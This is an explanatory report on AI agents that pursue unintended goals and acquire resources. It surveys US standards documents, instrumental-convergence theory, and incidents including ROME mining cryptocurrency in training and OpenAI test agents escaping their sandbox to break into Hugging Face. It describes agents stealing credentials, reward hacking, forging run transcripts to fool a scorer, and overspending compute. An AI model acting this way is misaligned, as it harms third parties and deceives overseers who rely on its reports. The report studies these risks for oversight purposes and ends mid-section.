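# Unintended goals and resource acquisition by AI agents: how standards, evaluations and government inquiries define, measure and address the risks

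## What the two risks are and how a standard can deal with them

An AI agent is a system that combines an AI model with software tools so that it can plan and take actions that affect things outside itself. Companies use agents to write and test code, handle email and buy goods. An agent's operator is the organisation or person that runs it and sets its task and limits.

Two risks arise once an AI agent has room to act. The first is unintended goal pursuit, in which the agent pursues a goal or uses means that its instructions did not include and its operator would not have approved. The second is resource acquisition, in which the agent obtains computing power ("compute"), money, credentials (passwords and digital keys) or access beyond what the operator gave it for the task. Both came up in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.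 Governments, standards bodies and AI companies now write documents about these risks. Any such document has to define the risk, specify what evidence would show it, and state what someone must then do.

### Agents and how they go wrong

In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards body, defined an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). A language model on its own only turns text into text. The scaffold gives the model the task and a list of tools, checks its reply for a command (run this program, open this web page), carries out the command and feeds the result back as new text. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the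 scaffold stops it. Nearly everything an agent does therefore passes through its scaffold, so the scaffold is a natural place for limits and logs, at least until the agent starts a program somewhere else.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has a very similar definition but adds that the agent acts "in service of a specified goal". Problems begin when the agent's behaviour diverges from that goal, and the literature has names for two ways this happens.

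Specification gaming means meeting the letter of an objective, such as a test score, while defeating its purpose. If a call centre ranks its staff by the number of calls they finish, some of them will hang up on difficult customers. The usual AI example is a coding agent that is told to make a program pass its tests and edits the tests instead of fixing the program.

A misaligned objective is an aim that guides a model's behaviour and differs from what its developer or operator intended. A model can acquire one because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and several different aims can produce the same high score. Similarly, a salesman whose firm wants loyal customers but pays him by the sale may, after ten years, want sales themselves. He may then go on selling even if he is moved to customer service on a fixed salary.

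A tester can detect gaming by comparing an agent's result with the purpose of the task. Identifying a misaligned objective is harder because it requires knowing what caused the behaviour, and a single observation rarely shows that. The agent that edited its tests may have acquired a general tendency to chase scores, or it may have found a shortcut once. To find out, a tester has to change the situation, for example by removing the score or offering a similar shortcut in an unrelated task, and see whether the behaviour persists. This work is slow, which is one reason documents on the subject tend to name misaligned objectives without defining them.

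### Telling the two risks apart

The coding agent that edits its tests pursues an unintended goal without acquiring new resources, because it already has permission to change every file in the project. To stop it, the operator would have to lock the test files, since limits on outside access would not prevent the edits.

Suppose an operator asks an agent to summarise customer complaints. The agent finds a password for the billing system in an old email, logs in and starts to issue refunds. It has pursued an unintended goal and acquired a new resource, access to the billing system, which made the damage possible.

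An agent can also acquire resources without being told to while pursuing exactly the goal its operator intended. For example, an agent that has until evening to finish a calculation might rent twenty extra servers on the company's account to meet the deadline. This is only resource acquisition if the operator would have agreed to it, but it is also unintended goal pursuit if the operator would have refused, since that term covers means as well as ends. The definitions are awkward because they depend on what an operator would have said, which operators seldom write down in advance.

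Finally, an agent may acquire resources because somebody told it to. For example, a tester may give an agent a small budget and tell it to get a server running, or a thief may tell an agent to steal login details. The tester learns what the agent can do but very little about whether it would do the same unasked. The instruction can also come from an attacker rather than the operator, through a command hidden in a web page that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the US agencies' guidance of October 2026 treats actions that result from prompt injection as instructed.

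To sort a real event into one of these cases, an investigator needs records of what the operator and anyone else told the agent, and of what access the agent had at the start. Without these records, the investigator would struggle to tell whether an agent rented a server because a tester told it to, because a thief told it to, or without instructions from anyone.

### Why many goals make resources useful

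The usual reason for expecting an agent to take resources that nobody told it to take is that resources help with almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources whatever their design, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), claiming that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, an idea now called instrumental convergence. Money, for example, is useful both for curing a disease and for collecting stamps.

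An agent chooses actions by how well they serve its goal. With more compute, money or access, it can reach more outcomes in addition to those it could already reach. The best outcome available to it is then at least as good as before, and for many goals it is better. So for many goals, the agent does better by acquiring resources first, unless acquiring them hinders the goal more than having them helps.

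Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They considered all the goals an agent could have in a given environment and asked how many of them are best pursued by taking the option that keeps more possibilities open.

A small example shows the mechanism. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to outcome A and nothing else. The right path leads to a second junction, where the agent can still choose between B, C and D. Now draw a goal at random, in such a way that each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one that the goal ranks highest. The left path is best only if A comes out on top, which has a probability of 1/4. The right path is best in the other three cases:

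P(right) = P(B) + P(C) + P(D) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4

So a randomly chosen goal favours the right-hand path 75% of the time. If 99 of 100 equally likely outcomes were on the right, the figure would be 99%. This preference comes entirely from the layout of the paths, since none of the goals includes keeping options open for its own sake.

The result has exceptions, and Turner and colleagues give one. They define POWER as roughly the value that an agent can expect to attain from a given position, averaged over possible goals. In one small environment, the action "north" leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the action "north-east" to a POWER of 2/3, yet north is the best action for only one third of goals. (This 3/4 is an average value on a scale from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to the 75% above.) Turner repeats the example in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and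 calls the pursuit of power a possible detour.

A road map with the same numbers illustrates this. The north road reaches three towns but takes a roundabout route to two of them. The north-east road runs straight to those two and never reaches the third. If each town is equally likely to be the traveller's favourite, the north-east road is the better choice two times out of three, even though the north road reaches more towns. Similarly, an agent with one hour's work to do has little reason to spend fifty minutes obtaining a faster machine.

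The main objection is that training does not draw a model's goal at random. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, and they select for behaviour that people rate well. If a model grabs servers during training and somebody notices, they will correct it. The 75% therefore describes a population of imaginable goals. Turning it into a probability for an actual agent would require knowing how training distributes goals, which the mathematics does not supply. The formal results also concern optimal policies, meaning agents that always find the best course of action. Present-day models do not always find it, and some may have nothing as stable as a goal.

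This objection holds against using the theorem to forecast what agents will do, but it is weaker against the informal argument. An agent can take resources without valuing them for their own sake, so a developer cannot rule out resource acquisition by checking that the agent's task is harmless. If developers reward agents for finishing long tasks, and extra compute helps to finish them, training may strengthen the habit of acquiring resources rather than remove it, as the objection assumes it will. An operator who makes extra resources hard to reach or expensive reduces the number of goals for which they are worth acquiring. Tests are needed to find out how often real agents acquire them.

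### What a test or a rule can act on

Tests and rules in this area target a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances. A capability is something the model can do when somebody asks it to and it tries. A propensity is how often the model does something without being asked. An affordance is a tool, permission or connection that lets the model act on a capability.

In the rented-server example, the model has the capability if it can open an account with a cloud provider, pay, and configure the machines. It has the propensity if it does this on its own initiative in a noticeable share of tasks. The affordances are the payment card and the network connection. An uninstructed rental requires all three, so a company can reduce the risk by working on any one of them. But they are not independent, because a sufficiently capable model can gain affordances that nobody gave it, as the complaint-summarising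 agent did when it found a password in an old email.

Capability, propensity and affordances also require different evidence. To measure capability, a tester tells the agent to perform an action and helps it succeed. To measure propensity, the tester gives the agent some other task, makes that action possible and counts how often the agent takes it. An operator can check affordances without running the model by reading the list of permissions, assuming the list is complete.

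The oldest rule about affordances is least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access that its task needs. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October guidance applies it to agents, saying operators should limit an agent's access to sensitive information, systems and tools to what the intended tasks require. The rule is easy to apply to a payroll program, which does the same thing every month, but agents are useful largely because people can give them open-ended tasks. Nobody can list in advance everything that such a task will need. Too little access makes the agent stop every few minutes to ask for permission, and too much defeats the purpose of the rule. Least privilege also doesn't change the agent's capability or propensity, so a single mistake in the permissions brings the whole risk back.

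Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only those with permission can read information. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or systems without permission, and availability means that systems work when their users need them. The agent with the billing password violates confidentiality when it reads customer records and integrity when it changes customers' balances. An agent whose jobs fill a shared computing cluster reduces availability.

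Describing agent risks this way is practical because companies already employ people who guard these properties and have tools for doing so. But the description can miss the harm done by an agent that overspends through an account its operator legitimately gave it, since that agent may read no secret, alter no protected record and block no other user. NIST has noticed this problem and, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, is considering splitting its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and another might cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, because a technically secure system can still cause harm.

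### What each kind of document can do

A request for information collects facts and opinions. NIST's request of January 2026 left companies free to ignore it, and the answers may inform later tests and guidelines. (Under the EU's AI Act the same phrase can mean a demand that a company must answer.)

Voluntary guidance goes further by defining terms and recommending particular steps. NIST often circulates a draft first. For example, its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (24 November 2026) invites public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, the added ability that an AI system gives its user. Companies can legally disregard such guidance. The NIST centre that works on advanced AI has little besides its expertise with which to enforce its views. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI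 companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

However, voluntary texts can gain legal weight over time. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) makes this point about commitments that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed, and courts consider reasonable conduct in negligence cases.

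A consensus standard is a technical specification that companies, experts and public bodies agree on within a standards organisation. NIST contributes from outside. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that one of NIST's working groups prepares "zero drafts", early texts that go into standardisation led by the private sector. A good standard is precise enough for an auditor to check a product against it. It becomes binding only when a contract or a law refers to it.

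Only a statute can by itself impose duties on companies and penalties for breaching them. Legislatures write statutes in broad terms and amend them slowly, so a code of practice may fill in the detail. Companies that sign the code can show that they meet the statute's requirements by following it. A developer framework is an AI company's own statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. The people who write it know the models best, but they can also rewrite it. Unless a statute requires the company to follow the framework, compliance depends on the company keeping its word.

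### "Super intelligence" in US federal documents

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in reports, websites, correspondence and other non-statutory documents. Agencies do not have to change older texts, so readers may find both terms in US documents. SI has the same meaning that AI already has in federal law, according to the order's full wording in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*).

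An "SI agent" in a federal document is therefore an ordinary AI agent. This can confuse readers because, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes, researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom's title uses that older sense.

NIST's centre for advanced AI began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the 2025 change as a turn away from "safety". The January 2026 request uses the name CAISI and the October guidance uses CAISSI, but both come from the same office.

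The order binds only federal agencies. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. A binding requirement for companies would probably need a formal rulemaking with an analysis of costs and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which Arnold & Porter note only Congress can adopt. A broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under the federal laws that rely on the current one.

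## Two incidents: cryptocurrency mining in training and the break-in at Hugging Face

Two incidents supply much of the public evidence on agents that take resources without being told to. A December 2025 paper describes an agent called ROME that mined cryptocurrency on its developers' machines during training. In July 2026, several hundred agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. The evidence on ROME amounts to about a page written by its developers. OpenAI's report on the break-in is 37 pages long, and an analysis by outside researchers is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

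### Mining during ROME's training

ROME is an open-source agent that writes code and works at a computer's command line. Its developers, a group affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, described the episode in *Let It Flow* (2025) under the collective name ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team. They trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning. In this training, the agent attempts a task in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), software scores the attempt, and the model is then updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers' sandbox system has rules for what each sandbox can reach over the network.

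Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to probe the company's internal network and what looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn coins. The team first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that ROME had started the calls that led to the traffic.

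In the case the team found most striking, ROME opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address that lets someone at that address bypass the firewall and reach the machine. It also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The task prompts did not ask for these actions, and the developers wrote that the tasks did not require them.

The researchers responded mainly with new training data. They sorted the unsafe behaviour in their logs into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of human-set limits, and untrustworthy reporting, such as hiding a side activity. They then built tasks with hidden hazards, such as a code-editing job where altering protected system files looks like a convenient shortcut, and prepared example runs that avoid the hazard for use in later training. This approach targets the agent's propensity for unsafe behaviour. Their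 account of the incident doesn't mention tightening the network rules, which would have removed an affordance, and gives no figure for how often the behaviour recurred.

Some of the account is easy to believe, because the first alarm came from a firewall that has no part in the training, the alerts recurred across runs, and developers who advertise a secure training system gain little by inventing an escape from it. But the account omits the number of episodes, the amount of computing power, ROME's tasks and the commands it ran, and it quotes no logs that an outsider could check. The wording also becomes more certain, with the firewall first flagging traffic "consistent with" mining and the team having "observed" mining a paragraph later. The account is reasonable evidence that ROME's runs launched the activity, but weak evidence about why.

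The developers call such events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The phrase recalls instrumental convergence, but behavior is instrumental only if it serves a goal, and the developers don't name one. Cryptocurrency would not raise ROME's score on a coding task unless ROME could spend it on something that helped with the task, and nothing in the account suggests that it could.

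Imitation would explain the mining without assuming that the agent had a goal. Models learn from code and command-line text, some of which shows people setting up mining software. An agent that tries many things in training may occasionally reproduce those commands. If the scorer checks only whether the agent finished the task, training does not discourage this behavior. The irregular timing of the mining fits this explanation.

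An attacker could also have been behind the incident. Intruders often install mining software on hijacked cloud machines and leave themselves a way back in, and the team found both. The logs show that ROME started the mining itself, but it could have done so on an attacker's orders. The developers built training tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and any of these could have contained a malicious package or a hidden instruction. They wrote that the task prompts did not request mining, but they did not say this about the files that came with the tasks.

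The account does not give the address to which the network would credit the mined coins. Mining software normally needs such an address, and knowing it could help to decide between these explanations. An address known from a criminal campaign would point to an attacker, a sample address from a public tutorial would point to imitation, and a newly created address would look more like a plan.

### The task that OpenAI had set its agents

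Investigators know far more about the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents did have instructions to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), most of the trouble arose in runs of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures hacking ability. In each task, the agent is told of a security flaw in a piece of software and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves success. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store, and they escaped through this store.

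The outside analysis was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that the instructions told each agent to use only the named flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another route. Each agent therefore had permission to attack one target program in one way.

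Many of the tasks had no solution, because the named flaw did not actually allow an attack. ExploitGym's creators had not intended this, and they estimate that it affects 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22% of the total, that no model had ever solved. (These figures fit together only if models got some correct answers by other routes, or if the creators' estimate is too high.)

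The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Dividing each group's share of the discussion by the number of tasks in the group shows how lopsided this is:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the discussion when given more time to work.

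### From a message board to a break-in

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. The following sequence combines the two reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In training runs, agents that lack files for their tasks start to leave notes for each other in the package store. The notes grow into a message board. |
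| 26 May | Agents have by now reached the internet, partly with information from the board. An OpenAI team notices some of this activity. |
| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator rights over the package store. An alert goes off, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic brings the store down. OpenAI takes it offline, restricts access and then resumes testing. |
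| 8–9 July | New agents set up another board in the rebuilt store and reach the internet again. |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shares them. |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems, and most of the board's active users join the attack. |
| 12 July | Agents reach administrator-level access. At about 01:30 UTC many of them stop running, for reasons the investigators could not establish. |
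| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents, informs Hugging Face and tells the public. |

No one connected the early signs at the time. One team had seen the board in May, as had the staff who responded to the June alert. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the board's significance when they dealt with the outage in July. After Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved on 20 July, nine days after they had got into Hugging Face's production systems. An alert about other agents, which were attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, had led to the discovery. When OpenAI contacted Hugging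 Face again, about stolen credentials it had found, the two companies realised they were investigating the same event.

By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the machines or processes that handle its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They also stored files in a customer's account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and attacked Hugging Face from a machine that someone else was renting from the cloud provider Modal.

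Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Around 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a version with more safeguards.

These are small shares of all the agents in the test, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. Even if the total had been only 10,000, the 700 attackers would be 7% of it. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. Whether an agent took part therefore seems to have depended a lot on whether it found the others. However, the agents that came across the board had often been looking for a way to cheat already, so they were not a random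 sample.

Once there, the agents assigned each other work, set up mailboxes and agreed on commands for vetoing a risky step. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

### What the agents were after

The August reports make it hard to defend the early view that the incident was a misunderstanding. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

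OpenAI concluded that the agents had tried to cheat by finding solutions online. It calls this reward hacking, which is specification gaming by a model that earns rewards in training or tests. Wijk and colleagues, however, think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and secondarily to steal answers.

According to their reconstruction, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything within hours of setting up the board. But the models' reasoning before they acted shows that they assumed the scorer would check the record of each run and reject any flag not obtained through the named flaw. They based this assumption on the paper that describes ExploitGym. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked.

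The assumption was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have passed by handing in the flags they had calculated on the first evening, so the break-in was unnecessary even for the purpose they gave.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Agents could have more than one reason: 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited a solution or the records of other runs. When the model had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. This differs from OpenAI's account mostly in emphasis, since both motives are ways to pass a test without doing what it asks.

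The percentages are uncertain because the researchers had no time to inspect the sorting closely. They also relied for most of their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and wrote that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The claim that the agents' reasoning recognised the attack as out of bounds has stronger support, because it rests on quoted reasoning. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

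The agents also tampered with the records of their own runs. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command from the real one. All the cases the researchers found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning around them was about fooling the automated scorer and almost never mentioned deceiving people. Operators who rely on transcripts still have reason to worry, because a forged record would mislead them too.

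Agents near the end of their budgets agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, because the results might help others. This is hard to explain as an attempt to pass their own tests, although several of these agents had already given up on passing and so had little to lose.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to training. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It later found in the training records that the model had increasingly learned to probe its surroundings for tools it was not supposed to use. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a specified time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Over the training run that OpenAI examined, unauthorised exchanges between agents did not become much more frequent, but the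 more serious ones, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, increased sharply.

This suggests that training had strengthened a habit, which would be closer to a misaligned objective than to a single shortcut. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the three investigators, suggested a simpler explanation. The system was just trying very hard to complete its task, in this reader's view, and talking to other agents and hiding information had become useful for this. That explains most of what happened, but not why some agents wrecked their own runs.

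After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and scaffold of OpenAI's commercial products. If this result holds up, a model's propensity in a bare test environment is a poor guide to its propensity in a product, and vice versa.

### How far the outside inquiry reached

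OpenAI set the dates for the inquiry and agreed on seven questions with the researchers, Wijk and colleagues. Six closely resemble questions that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, but focused almost entirely on the last week. It did not cover the origins of the behaviour in training or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The researchers spent six days at the company and could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could delete non-public information from their text, but they stated that no deletion had affected their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that, while drafting, they had kept in mind the risk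 of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted the kind of access that US law gives the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The objection is strong for the causes in training, which only OpenAI has examined. It is weaker for the numbers and the findings on motive, because the researchers had transcripts, including the models' reasoning, from the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. However, most of the transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, and some appeared to break off early.

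### What the two incidents have in common

Both incidents involve resource acquisition. ROME used processors for a purpose nobody had approved and opened a connection it was not supposed to have. OpenAI's agents obtained internet access, passwords and control of other companies' machines.

Only the Hugging Face case also shows what the resources were for. The agents broke into Hugging Face with stolen passwords to learn how to get a passing score. That goal was unintended, because OpenAI wanted to measure whether they could exploit the named flaw, and a faked pass would have invalidated the measurement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". ROME's mining shows that an agent can divert resources, but it is poor evidence that the agent had a goal of its own, because no one has identified a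 purpose for the mining.

The Hugging Face attack therefore fits the theory of instrumental convergence better, even though ROME's mining looks more like the textbook example. An agent with days to work on an impossible task can't make progress honestly, so it loses nothing by taking even a long detour to acquire resources. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the researchers sorted, 66 also showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. That interest is the closest either case comes to collecting resources first and finding a use for them later.

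For operators, the most useful point of comparison may be how the two incidents were detected. In both cases, the alert that exposed the agents came from ordinary security monitoring, not from the scores or training curves. Both companies' staff also misread the activity at first. Alibaba's team suspected an intruder, and in June OpenAI's staff thought the test could safely continue. The US agencies' guidance of October 2026 calls events like the one at Hugging Face "control incidents".

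### How often such incidents happen

Other disclosures in 2026 give some idea of frequency, but no general rate. In July Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests had found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation, or about one run in 23,500. This count was too low, because in August Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed, including those of a fourth incident from January 2026. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which adds that all four incidents arose in tests built by the same outside partner. The test instructions had wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. Separately, Anthropic's *Improving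 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model to which it had deliberately given internet access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases across the major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, but a list of cases doesn't give a rate. The rates that can be estimated differ widely. One run in 23,500 is about 0.004%, while 700 attackers among OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents could be several per cent. The conditions also differed. Anthropic counted runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, most of which probably gave the model little reason to seek outside help, whereas at OpenAI hundreds of agents with impossible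 tasks could talk to each other for days.

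## The 2026 US request for information on AI agent security

Six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US government asked for advice on securing such systems. CAISI, NIST's centre for advanced AI, published the request for information on 8 January 2026 under docket number NIST-2025-0035. It asked companies that build or run agents, and computer security researchers, to reply by 9 March. According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the centre wanted the answers for voluntary guidelines and its own research.

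MeriTalk describes the request as part of a Trump administration push to shift NIST's AI work from evaluating existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) to security practices and measurement. This may be why CAISI raised misaligned objectives as a computer security problem.

### The three classes of risk

NIST set aside the flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak login systems, and divided the remaining risks into three classes. Adversarial attacks use hostile data to mislead a model, either during use (prompt injection, for example) or during training (data poisoning). Backdoors are hidden behaviours deliberately built into a model. The third class covers models that nobody has attacked or tampered with but whose behaviour may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST gives the example of models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise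 pursue misaligned objectives", without defining either term.

Pursuing unintended goals and acquiring resources without instruction both fall under the notice's category of risks from uncompromised models. However, the notice doesn't mention agents that obtain money, computing power or credentials for themselves. Such behaviour is within its scope only if it threatens one of the three security properties.

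An investigator has to know an event's cause to classify it. ROME's cryptocurrency mining was an adversarial attack if a malicious package in its training files started it, but it belongs with uncompromised models if ROME was imitating commands it had learned. The break-in at Hugging Face is easier to classify because the agents' own reasoning explains it without an outside attacker. The agents breached confidentiality when they downloaded private code, and availability when their traffic brought down OpenAI's package store.

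CAISI also limited its request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which left out chatbots and systems that only look up documents to answer questions. It excluded the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, which NIST covers in other guidance, except where the misuse bore directly on the security of agents. The request therefore covered an agent that collects passwords on its own initiative, but not a thief who tells an agent to steal them. Evidence about the two cases overlaps, because a tester who measures how well an agent steals passwords on command also learns what it could do unasked.

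### The questions that bear on the two risks

CAISI grouped its questions under five headings and listed nine questions for respondents with little time. Seven of these nine are the most directly relevant to agents that pursue unintended goals or acquire resources.

| Question | What CAISI wanted to know | How it bears on the two risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Which threats do agents face that ordinary software does not? | An agent chooses its own means, which may include some that its operator would refuse. |
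| 1(d) | How have the threats changed, and how will they develop? | More capable models may find more ways to obtain access or money. |
| 2(a) | Which controls work in the model, in the agent system and in human oversight, and how mature are they? | Operators can restrict tools or require approval for purchases. |
| 3(a) | How can developers find threats before release, and how can anyone detect incidents afterwards? | Developers need tests of propensity, and operators need records of what agents did. |
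| 4(a) | How can an operator limit the environment in which an agent acts? | Limits on networks, accounts and budgets remove affordances. |
| 4(b) | How can changes to the environment reduce risk, and can operators undo unwanted actions? | An operator can cancel a rented server but can't recall a leaked password. |
| 4(d) | How can an operator monitor the environment? | New accounts, keys or machines may show that an agent is acquiring resources. |

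Specification gaming and misaligned objectives appear only in the notice's background section, not in its questions. Prompt injection is given as an example in question 2(a). Respondents could therefore answer every question without considering an agent that nobody had attacked, so it is hard to infer much from how many did.

### A rented server and a card the agent may use

A simple case tests how far the three security properties reach. A company gives an agent a payment card for cloud services and tells it to speed up a slow calculation, expecting it to improve the code. Instead, at 3 pm on a Friday, the agent rents 20 servers at $3 an hour each. The calculation finishes at 6 pm, but the agent leaves the servers running until somebody notices at 9 am on Monday, 66 hours after the rental began:

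20 servers × $3 per hour × 66 hours = $3,960

Only $180 of this paid for the three hours of useful work. The company would have refused the purchase if the agent had asked.

Confidentiality is intact if the agent read only the files it needed and the company already trusts the server provider with those files. Integrity is intact because the agent altered no data without permission, the result of the calculation is correct, and the billing record of the agent's purchases is accurate. Availability is intact because everyone else's systems kept working. The company has lost nearly $4,000 without harm to any of the three.

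The notice arguably covers behaviour that poses a *threat* to these properties, even if no harm has followed. Twenty servers left unwatched over the weekend fit that description, because they give an intruder more places to break in. The argument doesn't apply if the agent shuts the servers down at 6 pm. The company has still spent $180 that it didn't want to spend, but no security property covers that.

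With small changes, the story would fall within the notice. If the agent sends customer records to a provider that has no contract with the company, it breaches confidentiality. If it uses a manager's password to raise the card's limit, it changes a setting without permission and breaches integrity. If the rental uses up the company's quota of servers and the payroll program can't start, it harms availability. The notice therefore covers resource acquisition when an agent crosses a boundary around data or systems, but tends not to cover it when the agent's permissions allow more than its operator wants.

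CAISI's own work shows the same split. NIST reports that some models cheated in its tests of hacking ability by flooding servers with traffic until they crashed, instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Crashing a server harms availability. Other models looked up solutions on the internet or switched off checks in the code they were working on. All of this is specification gaming, but a model that is allowed to browse the web and edit the code can look up solutions or switch off checks without harming any of the three properties.

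### The case for treating it as a security problem

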